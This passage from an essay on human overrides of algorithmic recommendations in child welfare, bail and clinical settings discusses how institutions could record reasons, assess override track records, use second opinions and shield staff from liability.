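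The most common remedy is to require approval for each override. This discourages good overrides as well as careless ones, and the requirement usually applies in only one direction. In Allegheny County, a worker needed a signature to leave a high-scoring family alone but not to investigate it. A fairer system would ask for a short reason in both cases, or review a random sample of acceptances along with the overrides. The reason should be a specific point about the patient or family that can be checked later, such as "The program missed last year's X-ray", rather than "clinical judgement". *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians record their grounds for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting it, and that they not give the system's recommendation itself as grounds.

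Institutions could also give more discretion to people whose overrides have a good record. Angelova and colleagues found that one judge in ten beat the algorithm, but their estimates were too imprecise to identify those judges reliably. A hospital would need about 150 overrides with known outcomes to distinguish a doctor who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time. Someone who overrides 18% of cases would need more than 800 cases to reach that number, and someone who overrides 2% would need about 7,500. The average judge in the study had about 600 cases. More than half of the judges' overrides also sent people to jail, so nobody could see whether those people would have misbehaved if released.

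It may be easier to assess the reasons for overrides than the judges who make them. A court could pool all judges' overrides based on a particular reason, such as an out-of-state address, and find out within months whether they help. It could then discourage the reasons that fail and teach the ones that work. Angelova and colleagues suggest, for example, teaching judges to consider a defendant's finances before setting bail. Judges would still need some room to override for new reasons, because an unusual fact can be useful even if nobody has listed it.

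Second opinions, as in the hybrid confirmation tree, avoid the need for a long record. The AI Act already requires something similar for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before an organisation acts on it. A second opinion also spreads the blame, which makes overriding less frightening. The Colorado teams had this protection because five people had agreed on every decision.

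None of these remedies helps much if the person who overrides still faces the consequences alone. A hospital can't change how jurors think, but it can record the doctor's unaided reading and keep the program's error rates for use in court. It can also promise not to discipline anyone for a documented override that turns out to be wrong, and pay the legal costs itself. That would shift some of the risk to the organisation that chose the software and set the time allowed for each case.
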